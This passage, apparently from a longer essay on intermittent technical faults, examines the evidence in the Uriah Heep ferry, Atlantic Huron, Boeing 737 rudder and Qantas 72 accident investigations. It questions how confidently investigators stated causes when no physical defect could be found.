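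A joystick controlled both the nozzle and the deflector. Electronics converted its movements into signals that opened hydraulic valves, and oil pressure moved the rams attached to the nozzle and deflector. The ferry had two joysticks with separate control systems, but both depended on one hydraulic circuit with a single pump.

On the evening of 13 May 2016, the passenger ferry *Uriah Heep* was approaching Hythe Pier near Southampton with 15 passengers and three crew. The skipper pulled the joystick back, but the ferry did not slow down. When he increased the engine speed, the ferry accelerated forward. He shouted "no control", and seconds later the wheelhouse struck the underside of the pier at about 7 knots. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) described the accident and the tests that followed in *Passenger ferry Uriah Heep contact with Hythe Pier near Southampton, United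 Kingdom* (2017).

The next morning, the nozzle and deflector responded normally to both joysticks. On 26 September, a contractor tested the hydraulic circuit for the MAIB. The ferry was out of the water by then and could not run its main engine, so the contractor used a portable electric motor to drive the pump. The circuit again appeared to work, but the contractor noted that the oil was much cooler than it would have been in service.

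Hot oil is thinner, so more of it leaks past worn seals and through the narrow gaps inside valves, leaving less pressure to move a ram. Heat also makes metal expand, which can cause a close-fitting valve to stick. Either problem may not appear when the circuit is cold, so the September test provides little evidence about how the circuit behaved when hot. The test on the morning after the accident probably had the same weakness, because the engine had been off overnight.

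### From earlier incidents to a hydraulic fault

With no defect to examine, the MAIB relied heavily on the ferry's history:

| Date | Incident | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Hit a berth on the Thames with no astern drive | A failed load-sensing valve had left the deflector up |
| 27 May 2015 | Hit Town Quay, Southampton, with no astern drive | None; later tests were clean |
| 10 May 2016 | Propulsion responded slowly after leaving Hythe | A hydraulic oil leak |
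| 13 May 2016, morning | Starboard joystick was stiff | None reported; the stiffness went after an engineer took the mechanism apart and reassembled it |
| 13 May 2016, evening | Hit Hythe Pier with no astern drive | None; later tests were clean |

The MAIB began with the fact that the ferry accelerated. The engine was working, so the jet must still have been pushing the ferry ahead, which meant the deflector had not moved into place or had moved very slowly. Either the skipper had not commanded astern drive correctly, the command had not reached the hydraulics, or the hydraulics had not acted on it.

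The MAIB could not exclude human error because the ferry did not record control movements. The ferry was also difficult to handle, and nothing in the wheelhouse showed the position of the nozzle or deflector. Even a working deflector took about four seconds to move at that engine speed, during which the ferry would cover about 14 metres at 7 knots. A skipper who pulled the joystick back late and then increased the engine speed too soon would have felt a similar surge ahead.

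There was also good evidence against this explanation. The skipper had 25 years' experience in the role and had worked on this ferry since it returned to service in 2015. He had adjusted heading and speed normally during the crossing, and he warned the crew before the impact. After the accident, someone reported finding the joystick in a position that usually gave astern drive. The joysticks stayed where a skipper left them, although the crash had wrecked the wheelhouse around them.

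The 2015 accident is the best evidence for a mechanical cause. That time too, the skipper pulled the joystick back, saw that the ferry did not slow, increased the engine speed and felt the ferry accelerate. He then reduced the engine speed and switched to the other control system, but still could not get astern drive. Neither the deflector's normal delay of a few seconds nor a fault in one joystick explains this well. If both accidents had the same cause, it was probably in something the two control systems shared.

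The MAIB took this to be the hydraulic circuit. The 1999 valve failure had shown one faulty hydraulic part could leave the deflector up, and the oil leak three days before the Hythe accident showed the circuit had recently been in poor condition.

But the 2015 accident had no confirmed cause either. After it, the operator replaced several hydraulic components and fitted an oil cooler as a precaution. By then the propulsion system was passing its tests, so the replacements could not show which part, if any, had been faulty. On the Coastal Inspiration, by contrast, the engineers replaced the amplifier while the handle was still not working, and saw the handle start working again. The Uriah Heep hit Hythe Pier almost a year after the first accident at Southampton. If a hydraulic fault caused both accidents, either it was in a part the operator had not replaced or a new part had developed the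 same problem.

### Was "almost certainly" justified?

The MAIB concluded that a mechanical failure in the hydraulic circuit "almost certainly" caused the loss of control. Elsewhere in the same report, it called mechanical malfunction only "more likely" than human error. These statements are inconsistent, because a hydraulic failure is one kind of mechanical malfunction and cannot be more probable than mechanical malfunction as a whole. For illustration, if there were an 85% chance of a malfunction and an 85% chance that any malfunction was hydraulic, the chance of a hydraulic failure would be 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

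"Almost certainly" makes more sense as a judgement about where the malfunction was, assuming there was one. Readers could easily miss that condition. The BBC headline, *Hythe ferry pier crash caused by mechanical failure*, had no qualification, although the article quoted the MAIB's wording.

A later accident weakened the argument that the hydraulics were at fault. The ferry returned to service in 2022 under a new owner, Jetstream Tours, as the Thames Kestrel; the MAIB's reports under the two names give the same ship number. The ferry now had replacement hydraulic components but kept the original design of electronic controls. On 19 July 2023, the steering locked hard to starboard while the ferry was crossing the Thames. The skipper switched to the other electronic system, but this did not help.

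MAIB's *Contact with brow of pier by passenger ferry Thames Kestrel* (2024) traced the failure to a feedback potentiometer, a sensor that measures position electrically for the control system. Vibration had loosened the sensor, allowing it to rotate and send a false signal. Both electronic steering systems used this same sensor.

The two control systems were therefore less independent than they had seemed. If a failure remains after the skipper switches from one to the other, the fault may be in a shared electronic part instead of the hydraulics. This sensor served the steering, but the 2016 accident at Hythe involved the deflector, so the sensor does not explain it. The MAIB did not revisit its earlier conclusion. Hydraulic failure is still the best explanation for the 2016 accident, given the earlier valve failure and leak, but the evidence makes it probable rather than almost certain.

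### Atlantic Huron: a repair that seemed to work

On the Atlantic Huron, a cargo ship on the Great Lakes, technicians did find a defect after the first failure. The ship had a single controllable-pitch propeller. Oil reached the propeller's hub through an oil distribution box, a housing mounted around the drive shaft. A pin called a torque stay kept the box from turning with the shaft. A mechanical linkage carried the blades' position back to the control valves and gauges.

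On 26 June 2020, the captain of the *Atlantic Huron* ordered astern pitch, but the propeller blades went to full ahead. The crew stopped the engine and anchored in open water. According to NTSB's *Contact of Bulk Carrier Atlantic Huron with the Soo Locks* (2021), technicians found that a bearing had come out of position and jammed the feedback arm. The box could also slide an inch or more along the shaft, which they attributed to a worn torque stay. They freed the jammed parts, replaced the bearing and packed the stay with shims. The system passed a short sea trial, and on 30 June machinists fitted a new torque stay.

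The ship then completed three dockings and a passage through the Soo Locks, between Lake Superior and Lake Huron, without trouble. Early on 5 July, as it approached the locks again, the second mate completed an arrival checklist that included confirming that propulsion worked ahead and astern. About two hours later, the captain ordered full astern, but the ship sped up from 3.8 knots to 7.1. The pitch gauge fluctuated at first, then settled at full astern while the blades were driving the ship ahead. The ship hit a pier at 6.8 knots, causing an estimated $2.2 million of damage.

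A technician from the manufacturer then took the box apart, which nobody had done in June. A set screw had worked loose, allowing a pin to back out and damage the feedback arm. The manufacturer required thread-locking fluid, an adhesive that stops screws from loosening, but the technician found no trace of it. The NTSB concluded that the same problem had probably caused the June failure.

According to maintenance records, the screw was last removed in 2016. Investigators could not determine whether anyone had applied the fluid then, yet the probable cause statement attributed the accident to a failure to use it, and an NTSB press release, *Maintenance Error Leads to $2.2M Marine Accident* (2021), attributed it to the screw's incorrect installation. The absence of residue makes the omission a reasonable inference, but nobody had a record of it.

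### Why the quiet days proved little

The June repair was misleading partly because technicians found a worn torque stay, a plausible cause of the failure, and the system worked after they corrected it. But they had also freed the jammed parts and replaced the displaced bearing, which could restore normal operation for a while regardless of what had moved the parts. The sea trial showed that the propeller worked that day but couldn't show whether the parts would stay in position.

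The five days without trouble were little evidence that the repair had worked. After the work in 2016, the ship had run for about four years before the first recorded failure of this kind, so five days without a failure would be likely even if the screw were still loosening. The fault may have been causing failures more often by June. If they came at random every nine days on average, which is the gap between the two failures, a five-day period without one would still occur 57% of the time with no repair.

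A loosening screw does not cause failures at random, because it may need to move some distance before it causes trouble. The fault may therefore be least likely to appear in the first days after someone puts the parts back. The Dali's months without a trip, after failures every few days, were much better evidence of a successful repair.

If the technicians had opened the box in June, they might have found the loose screw without waiting for another failure. The NTSB considered it understandable that they had not, since their repairs did not require it and the sea trial had gone well. That is a fair judgement of their conduct, but the trial could not replace an inspection of the parts inside.

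### What operators did without a confirmed cause

Because nobody had identified a physical cause, BC Ferries made the same kind of failure easier to notice and survive. An alarm now sounds in the engine room if the Power Limited light stays on for more than 15 seconds. Crews must start the bow propeller 0.9 nautical miles from the berth and test it by 0.4 nautical miles. Before the accident, a senior master's directive had allowed them to leave the test until 0.15 nautical miles. On the day of the crash, the Coastal Inspiration's master first used the bow propeller at that distance, less than two minutes before impact. The voyage recorder showed that he had not tested it during his 10.5-hour shift.

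The company also began to drill bridge crews in emergency control. After the handle failed, the master had pressed the emergency buttons, but they did nothing because he had not first turned the switch from normal to emergency. Crews regularly used that switch to hold the blades still at the dock. The master and chief officer had both been trained on the emergency controls, but regular drills for propulsion failures had been left to the engine room. Two masters who tried the backup after the crash found that it worked.

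In January 2013, soon after the new procedure was introduced, a starter problem kept one of the ferry's two propulsion motors from starting as the ship approached Duke Point, according to the Nanaimo Bulletin. The crew steered clear of the dock and a tug brought the ship in. The Times Colonist reported that the problem was separate from the one in 2011. Island Tides (2013) credited the earlier test with giving the crew enough room to abort the landing. An early test of the bow propeller can catch many kinds of fault, including ones not seen before.

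The Atlantic Huron's captain could also limit the damage without a diagnosis, by using the main engine's emergency stop button. He spent the first few minutes trying to find out from the engineers what was wrong. The company had no procedure for a loss of pitch control in restricted waters. The NTSB called for specific procedures on ships with controllable-pitch propellers and for crews to practise them, and the company began reviewing its emergency plans.

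The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which regulates British shipping, withdrew the Uriah Heep's passenger certificate, and the operator sold the ferry. The agency required a backup steering system before the ferry could carry passengers again. Jetstream Tours fitted a tiller arm that a crew member at the stern could move with ropes and pulleys.

The crew used this tiller when the steering locked in July 2023. But the skipper tried to berth as usual while relaying steering orders to the stern, and the ferry came in too fast and hit the pier. The owner has since told its skippers to take the ferry to a safe place and call for help before trying to berth under manual steering.

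## The Boeing 737 rudder: reproducing a fault after two unexplained crashes

The ships survived their accidents, so engineers could run most of the suspect equipment again, but two Boeing 737 crashes left burned wreckage and no survivors to interview. On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was lining up to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled right, pitched nose down and hit the ground within about ten seconds, killing all 25 people on board. On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427 rolled left as it approached Pittsburgh and crashed less than half a minute later, killing 132 people.

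A third 737, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, swung and rolled to the right without warning near Richmond, Virginia, on 9 June 1996. Its pilots regained control and landed.

The NTSB eventually concluded that the rudders of both crashed aircraft had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' commands. It set out most of the evidence in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999). By then engineers had made the rudder's hydraulic valve jam in a laboratory and shown that a jam could reverse the rudder. They had much less evidence that the valve had jammed in flight.

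### What the recorders left out

The rudder is the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right, a motion called yaw. Yaw also makes an airliner roll, because the wing that swings forward gains lift. Pilots move the rudder with pedals and control roll with a wheel that moves panels on the wings.

Flight 585's data recorder stored only altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and radio use. Flight 427's stored 13 readings, including roll and pitch. Neither recorded the position of the rudder, the pedals or the control wheel, and US rules did not require it. Both stored the heading once a second, but an unloaded 737 rudder can swing from centre to its limit in less than half a second.

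In the first inquiry into flight 585, investigators could not operate the power control unit, the hydraulic device that moves the rudder, because fire had damaged it too badly. Twice in the week before the crash, pilots had reported unexplained rudder movements, and mechanics had replaced parts of the yaw damper, which makes small automatic rudder corrections. Another possible cause was a rotor, a rolling tube of air that strong winds over the mountains could have produced. In December 1992, after a 21-month investigation, the NTSB said it "could not identify conclusive evidence" to explain the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Report* (1993).

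Investigators had already considered a mechanism similar to the one they later blamed. In July 1992, a ground check on another United 737 found a rudder anomaly. The inquiry into it showed that the valve could reverse the rudder if its two moving parts jammed together and travelled too far. Investigators measured the valve from flight 585 and correctly ruled this out, because the valve's dimensions did not allow it. Nobody had yet realized that a different jam could also reverse the rudder.

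### A valve inside a valve

The power control unit pushes the rudder with a force of nearly 6,000 pounds. A valve controls the direction by sending hydraulic fluid to one side or the other of a piston. Inside the valve, a rod called the primary slide moves within a hollow secondary slide, which moves within a fixed housing. Each slide normally travels about 1.1 mm either way. The primary slide moves first, and the secondary moves only when the primary cannot supply enough fluid to keep up with the command.

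Having two slides should also protect against a jam. If the secondary slide sticks to the housing while open for left rudder, the pilot can press the right pedal to move the primary slide the other way. The two flows then cancel, and the rudder should stop moving.

When the secondary slide in the rudder control unit is stuck, a fast, hard press on the pedal can bend the small levers that move the slides, letting the primary slide travel past its intended stop. Its openings then line up with the wrong passages, so fluid pushes the rudder left when the pilot is pressing right. Boeing engineers discovered this in late 1996 while examining data from NTSB tests.

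In November 1996 the NTSB used a tool to jam the secondary slides of three units. All three worked normally when the input was slow. When it was faster than the unit could follow, each of them could stall or reverse, but the jam had to be further from the neutral position in some units than in others:

| Unit | Smallest gap between secondary slide and housing | Jam position at which the rudder stalled or reversed, left | Same, right |
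|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4.8 micrometres | 38% of travel | 54% |
| USAir 427 | 3.3 micrometres | 12% | 41% |
| Eastwind 517 | 4.3 micrometres | 17% | 30% |

The units from the two upsets were therefore more prone to reversal than the new one, although three units are too few to show how unusual they were. USAir 427's unit had passed the manufacturer's acceptance test several times since the crash, but that test measured the unit's performance without jamming a slide.

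Boeing later fitted the jamming tool to a parked 737 so people could feel the effect. An NTSB investigator pressed hard on the left pedal and felt it push back until it reached its upper stop. The reversal ended when he stopped pressing if the slide was jammed about a quarter of the way along its travel, but continued after he relaxed if it was jammed about halfway.

### Crossover airspeed

A pilot may be able to hold the wings level with the control wheel even if the rudder goes hard over. In flight, air pressure limits how far the hydraulic unit can push the rudder, a maximum called the blowdown limit. Below a speed called the crossover airspeed, even turning the control wheel fully can't counter the roll from a rudder at that limit.

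Flight tests in 1995 found a crossover airspeed of 187 knots for a 737-300 with the same flap setting and about the same weight as USAir 427. USAir 427 was flying at about 190 knots when the upset began. Pulling back on the control column raises the crossover airspeed because the wings must then carry more load. A pilot who pulls back to stop a descent, as most would, can therefore lose the little roll control that remains. Eastwind 517 was flying at about 250 knots, which helps explain why its crew survived.

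Pilots could recover in the simulator if they knew the fault was coming, immediately turned the wheel all the way and let the nose drop to keep the speed up. Recovery was much less likely when they didn't follow this technique. These results show that recovery was physically possible but provide little evidence about whether a surprised crew could have done it.

### Hot fluid in a frozen valve

The investigators still had to explain why the slide would jam. USAir 427's unit worked normally when they ran it with gas in the hydraulic fluid and applied sudden loads. When they held it still under pressure to let fine particles build up, it became only slightly stiffer. In separate tests, they put chips of various materials into valves of the same type. The valves cut through every chip except one of hardened steel, which jammed the primary slide and left a mark. The accident valve had no such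 mark, so a chip was unlikely to have caused a jam.

Temperature offered a way to jam the slide without leaving debris. If hot fluid enters a cold valve, the slide can warm and expand before the thicker housing does, closing a gap of a few thousandths of a millimetre. On the advice of an independent technical panel, the NTSB tested a new unit and USAir 427's unit in August and October 1996. The staff chilled each valve to between −27 and −40°F (−33 to −40°C) and then let in warmer fluid:

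| Condition | Fluid hotter than valve by | New unit | USAir 427 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hydraulic systems | 50–60°F | Normal | Normal |
| Simulated overheating | About 100°F | Normal | Normal |
| Hot fluid sent directly into a cold, unpressurized unit | Up to 180°F | Normal | Jammed briefly |

In the last condition, the unit from USAir 427 responded correctly to three commands and then stuck at full left rudder for about five seconds. It stuck again in repeat tests, usually for about a second. The October data indicated that the secondary slide had jammed to the housing and that the primary slide had travelled too far. The fluid flow was consistent with a momentary reversal, although nobody saw the unit move the wrong way. Afterwards, the slides had no marks from the jams, and the unit passed its acceptance test again.

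The test conditions were far outside those of normal flight. In December 1996, Boeing put sensors on the rudder unit of a 737 and flew it at 35,000 feet. The valve housing was at 35°F, and the two supplies of fluid entering the unit were at 22 and 34°F. The valve was about 75°F warmer than in the test that jammed it. Circulating fluid evidently keeps the valve and the fluid at similar temperatures.

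A failed pump could heat the fluid, but the test that simulated one produced a temperature difference of only about 100°F, and both units worked normally. USAir 427 was at 6,000 feet when the upset began, where the air was about 47°F, and its crew never mentioned an overheated hydraulic system. Boeing later tested a valve with about half the clearance of USAir 427's, and it also jammed, but only when the temperature difference was at least 145°F.

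The thermal tests did not find the trigger for the crash. In its probable cause statement, the NTSB attributed the crash to a jam without identifying what caused the jam. The tests did show that a jam can clear itself and leave no trace, so the clean valve in the wreckage was only weak evidence against a jam.

### Working back from the aircraft's motion

Because no recorder had stored the rudder's position, Boeing and the NTSB had to calculate it from the aircraft's motion. In Boeing's method, called kinematic analysis, engineers fitted smooth curves to the recorded readings, found how fast the motion was changing, and calculated the forces needed to cause that change. They then used Boeing's aerodynamic models to find control positions that would produce those forces.

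Readings taken once a second make this calculation fragile. If ψ is the heading, its acceleration at time *t* is roughly:

ψ(*t* + 1) − 2ψ(*t*) + ψ(*t* − 1)

An error of half a degree in the middle reading changes the calculated acceleration by one degree per second squared. Several curves can also pass through the same readings, and each gives a different history of rudder movement.

The NTSB preferred to work forwards from an assumed set of control positions. Its engineers simulated the flight, compared the result with the recording, and changed the assumptions until the two matched. This avoided the curve-fitting, but more than one set of assumptions might still fit.

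Good evidence indicated that the rudder had gone left. Test pilots tried about ten kinds of failure in a simulator, including lost engine power, jammed flaps and a faulty yaw damper. Only a rudder driven to its limit gave results broadly like the recording. One engine in reverse, for example, would have needed a thrust difference of about 37,900 pounds to produce the recorded yaw, but the engines could supply only about 13,300. AVweb's *USAir 427* reports that US Airways, formerly USAir, said all parties seemed to agree that the rudder had moved fully left.

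The cause of that movement was harder to infer. The wake of a Boeing 727 about four and a half nautical miles ahead had just swung USAir 427's nose left. In the NTSB simulation that best matched the recording, the first officer pressed the right pedal to correct this, but the rudder went to its left limit. The engineers had assumed a jam when they set up the simulation, so the match showed only that a jam could explain the recording.

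The modelers had also adjusted the effect of the wake. Their first model implied that the first officer had turned the control wheel fully at a modest angle of bank. They considered that reaction excessive, so they changed the wake's effect until the wheel turned by 60 degrees. They also extended two of the tail's encounters with the wake by fractions of a second to improve the match. The simulation fitted the recording whether the pilot pushed on the rudder pedal with 400 pounds of force and then eased to 200, or pushed with about 70 pounds throughout.

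The simulated heading matched the recorded heading best when the secondary slide was jammed fully open. Test equipment could not hold the slide there, so no one had tested the unit from either upset aircraft in that position, and the speed and force assumed for it were Boeing's estimates. The NTSB's simulator also relied on Boeing's models of the aircraft, so the two organisations' results were not fully independent.

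### What the Eastwind crew added

Eastwind 517 gave investigators a live witness and an undamaged rudder system. The captain said he felt a bump on the right pedal, and then the aircraft yawed and rolled right. He "stood pretty hard" on the left pedal, turned the wheel left and added power on the right engine. The pedal felt stiffer than normal and did not seem to respond properly. The upset ended several seconds after the crew switched off the yaw damper.

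This aircraft's yaw damper was also out of adjustment and could move the rudder 4.5 degrees to the right instead of the usual 3. Chafed wiring could have caused a short circuit that commanded the full 4.5 degrees. Such a short circuit would explain the start of the upset without a jammed slide.

The NTSB tested this by flying the same aircraft again and commanding a 4.5-degree yaw damper fault. The captain reacted in 0.6 seconds, and the aircraft banked 4.5 degrees and changed heading by about 2 degrees. In the real upset, it had banked 10 degrees within two seconds and changed heading by 4.1 degrees in one second. When the test pilots set the rudder 6 degrees to the right and the captain released the pedals, the aircraft banked 8 degrees, and he said "that was more like it". The rudder had therefore probably moved further in the real upset than the yaw damper alone could move it. The comparison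 isn't exact, because the captain was expecting the fault this time, and a slower reaction would have allowed more roll.

His account of the pedals is less helpful. Five days after the upset, he estimated that he had pushed the left pedal down 3 or 4 inches, which is close to its full travel. That would be hard against a jammed valve, because each inch after the first takes about 300 pounds of force. Two years later, he estimated an inch or two. This fits a jam better, but by then the reversal theory had been known for more than a year and could have influenced his memory.

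Mechanics replaced the power control unit, the yaw damper's electronics and the wiring between them before the aircraft returned to service. The aircraft had no further reported rudder trouble up to March 1999. Because the mechanics replaced all three at once, the lack of later reports doesn't show which part had been at fault.

### Boeing's alternative

In a submission available from the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022), Boeing listed rudder system failures and possible crew actions and judged each against a definition of probable cause. The list included the reversal, but Boeing called the 737's potential failure modes "highly unlikely" and said the recorder data could not prove what had happened, as AVweb reported.

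Boeing also worked out how the first officer of USAir 427 could have caused the upset. In this version, the wake rolls the aircraft left and he turns the wheel hard right. He also presses the left pedal, eases off, then presses it again and holds it down until the aircraft hits the ground. The rudder reaches much the same position as in the NTSB's version, but in two movements. A recording of the pedal positions would have shown which version was right.

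The NTSB doubted that a pilot would respond to a wake by applying full rudder and holding it. It had flown a 737 through the smoke-marked wake of a 727 about 150 times, and the test pilots described the encounters as routine, though they added that a strong wake would be startling if it came without warning. Boeing's test pilot said he had felt nothing that would prompt a pilot to use the rudder that way. At the NTSB's 1999 meeting, its staff argued that the crews of both crashed planes had responded calmly to rough air before the aircraft rolled the opposite way from what they intended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*.

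Boeing's version also requires the first officer to have made opposing inputs, with the wheel fully right and the left pedal fully down, for more than 20 seconds. People do press the wrong pedal under stress, but they usually have less time to notice the mistake. In *USAir 427*, the pilots' union, ALPA, blamed a jammed secondary slide. Boeing had an interest in clearing its aircraft, and the union in clearing its members, so neither party's conclusion adds much to the evidence it cited.

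### From "can happen" to "did happen"

No single test reproduced the whole failure. The thermal tests jammed the accident unit, but at temperatures the aircraft would not have encountered. Engineers produced a sustained reversal, but only by jamming the slide with a tool. The simulation reproduced the aircraft's motion by assuming both a jam and a reversal. Each test supports one step in the proposed sequence, but the first step, the slide sticking during an ordinary approach, is still unexplained.

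The NTSB's conclusion about USAir 427 is still reasonable. The recording strongly indicates that the rudder went to its limit. The candidate explanations are a rare mechanical fault that can leave no trace and a rare pilot error that lasted until impact. The wake tests make pilot error less likely, and the accident unit was unusually easy to reverse. Because the argument depends on comparing these two explanations, it would weaken if someone found another way for the rudder to move. The NTSB partly reflects this in its wording, stating without qualification that the rudder moved to its blowdown limit but saying only that a reversal "most likely" moved it there.

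The case for United 585 is weaker. Its recorder did not store roll or pitch, the air was rough, and nobody could operate the burned valve. Even so, NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585, Boeing 737-200* (2001) gave it the same probable cause as USAir 427, in almost the same words. The revised finding drew on evidence from both crashes and the Eastwind incident.

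New weather data weakened the main alternative explanation, an atmospheric rotor. Simulations showed that a rotor would need to turn at about 0.6 radians a second, or one full turn in ten seconds, to make a 737 extremely difficult to control. In a 1997 field study near Colorado Springs, the fastest rotor turned at 0.05 radians a second. Winds on the day of the crash were two or three times stronger than those in the study, so a rotor that day might have reached 0.15, a quarter of the rate needed. The NTSB had left open the possibility of a rotor in 1992 but later called it "very unlikely", in findings reproduced in *United Airlines*, an online accident record.

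Ruling out a rotor makes a rudder fault more probable, but it does not show which fault occurred. Much of the evidence that United 585's rudder reversed came from USAir 427 and Eastwind. Three similar upsets support a common cause only to the extent that each one separately points to it, and investigators could not tell from United 585's own data whether the rudder had reversed or had gone hard over for some other reason. A reversal is still the best available explanation, but it should have been stated more cautiously than the one for USAir 427.

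### The redesign

Boeing could change the valve without accepting the NTSB's account. It said the unlikely failure modes could be eliminated, and that limiting the rudder's power would reduce the danger from a mechanical fault or a pilot's mistake. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that by June 2001 Boeing had redesigned and refitted the rudder power control units on all 737s flown in the United States.

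When Boeing first certified the 737, engineers tested one valve under the conditions they assumed it would meet. The qualification tests for the redesigned valve included conditions harsher than Boeing expected in service, such as an overheated hydraulic system. Some of the new secondary slides fractured, a problem that the redesign introduced.

The NTSB was also concerned about the rest of the rudder system. The 737 was the only large airliner with two wing-mounted engines to have both a single rudder panel and a single main actuator. The others had split panels, multiple actuators or manual systems. When a wing-mounted engine fails, thrust from the other engine turns the nose hard to one side, so the rudder has to be powerful enough to counter it. That power also makes the rudder dangerous when it moves the wrong way.

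In February 1995, the NTSB made three recommendations asking the Federal Aviation Administration to require recorders that store more readings, and it marked one of them urgent. No one had yet discovered the kind of jam that the NTSB later blamed.

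## Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230: corrupted flight data with no physical trace

Investigators of the 737 crashes could test a rudder valve but had no record of what the rudder had done. After Qantas flight 72 landed safely, investigators had the aircraft, detailed recordings and the suspect computer, which passed every test.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected and a stream of warnings began. Two minutes later the nose dropped without any command from the pilots, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia.

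*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traced the pitch-downs to a unit that sent out false flight data and to flight control software that failed to filter out a few of the false readings. The bureau could fully explain the software's part, but it never learned what made the data unit malfunction.

### A gap in the filter

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so an A330's flight control computers lower the nose before that happens. Three air data inertial reference units each send the computers a separate reading of the angle.

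For most quantities the computers used the middle of the three readings, so one wild value had no effect. Airbus could not do this for angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong, which makes the middle reading wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, and compared all three readings 25 times a second to catch a bad one.

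If a reading stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Meanwhile, as soon as reading 1 or 2 jumped away, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. When the hold ended, they accepted the next pair of readings without comparing or smoothing them. A second spike at that moment went straight through:

| Time after first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value the computers used |
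|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | back to normal | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

At 26 degrees, two automatic protections together moved the elevators, the panels on the tail that control pitch, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilot's sidestick had no effect.

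The recorder had stored angle-of-attack spikes of 50.6 degrees at about the time of both pitch-downs, but Airbus had to work out their exact timing by simulation. The recorded elevator movements were enough to reproduce the aircraft's motion, which ruled out turbulence, and the pilots' recorded inputs could not have started those movements. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have caused the first pitch-down if the second spike continued for about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended. The second pitch-down required at least four spikes in a more complicated pattern.

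This is stronger evidence than the rudder simulations for USAir 427, because here the simulation had to match elevator positions stored by the recorder. The fault messages also fitted. Each flight control computer has two channels that sample the readings at slightly different times, so the channels would have disagreed briefly after the second spike, and the aircraft recorded the messages that such a disagreement produces.

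The filter had a design fault that was present in every A330 and A340. Airbus had introduced the fault in 1991 or 1992 while correcting another problem found in flight tests. Airbus's safety analysis covered several kinds of bad reading but not repeated spikes, which neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen before. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the fault by systematically trying all types of input, especially at the points where the filter changed modes.

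### Altitudes under the wrong label

The data unit sends each quantity as 32 bits, eight of which form a label identifying the quantity. Many of the false Mach numbers (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) matched the aircraft's altitude at that moment, as if the unit had sent altitude data under the Mach label. The angle-of-attack spikes may have arisen the same way.

The investigators also used the recordings to locate the error inside the unit. The unit uses angle of attack to correct its altitude calculation, but altitude did not change when the angle spiked, so the error must have entered after that calculation. A later check should have rejected any Mach number above 1, but two values of 1.016 were sent marked as valid, so the error came after that check too. Finally, the unit adds a parity bit, which lets a receiver detect damaged data. The parity bits were correct,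 so the data was already wrong when the unit added them. The only remaining stage was the one in which the central processor assembled each string from values held in memory.

Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, listed 24 ways in which the processor could have mixed up the data. It found that 19 would have had different effects from those observed and four were unlikely. The remaining one, a mistake in queuing data for transmission, explained many of the spikes but not some false heater warnings or the errors in the unit's inertial readings. The ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure* records that in November 2010 the manufacturer still could not identify the exact mechanism.

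The unit had stored no fault messages from the flight, and it worked normally after someone switched it off and on again.

### Two failures in one unit

About 8,000 units of this model had run for 128 million hours in total, and the ATSB knew of only three failures of this kind. The first was in September 2006, on the same Qantas aircraft. The crew had false stall warnings for 30 minutes, but the filter prevented any pitch-down. The third was on another Qantas A330 in December 2008.

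The first two failures occurred in unit 4167. If all 8,000 units had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any two of the three failures occurring in the same unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. The third failure was in unit 4122, whose processor board was only 42 places from unit 4167's in the production sequence. Most units ran the same software as these two, so the ATSB concluded that both probably had a marginal hardware weakness. It could not tell how many other units shared the weakness, because the manufacturer had not recorded which batches of chips went into each board.

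All three failures happened within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth, which is near a powerful naval radio transmitter, and many people suspected that the transmitter was involved. The ATSB calculated that on 7 October it could have induced a current in the aircraft's wiring only about 1/25,000 as strong as the unit was designed to withstand. Qantas operated both of the suspect units, so a weakness in them would tend to concentrate the failures on Qantas routes even without any effect from the transmitter.

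### Eliminating the triggers

A hardware weakness did not explain why the unit failed on those particular flights. Once the spikes began they continued until the crew shut the unit down, so the ATSB looked for a single event that could have put the processor into a bad state. Its assessments were:

| Possible trigger | Main evidence against it | ATSB assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted software | The stored software was intact after the failures | Very unlikely |
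| Software bug | Two failures in one unit and one in another, but none in thousands more with the same code | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault alone | Inspection and testing found no damage | Very unlikely |
| Heat, vibration or other physical conditions | Normal conditions in flight; clean stress tests | Very unlikely |
| Interference from aircraft systems | Clean tests; nothing unusual in measurements on board | Unlikely |
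| Interference from passengers' devices or cargo | No source found; clean tests | Very unlikely |
| Interference from outside the aircraft | Signals too weak; clean tests | Very unlikely |
| Single-event effect | No test on the affected units | Not enough evidence to estimate |

The stress tests included vibration, 15 hours of hot and cold cycles with the power switching on and off, and a run under a heat shroud. None of them produced a spike. Unit 4167 was six years old in October 2008, and the ATSB put typical A330 use at 4,500 hours a year, so the unit had probably failed about once in 14,000 hours. At that rate, 15 hours of testing had about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. The clean result is evidence only about heat and vibration, which were much more severe in the tests than in flight.

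### Why a particle strike remained possible

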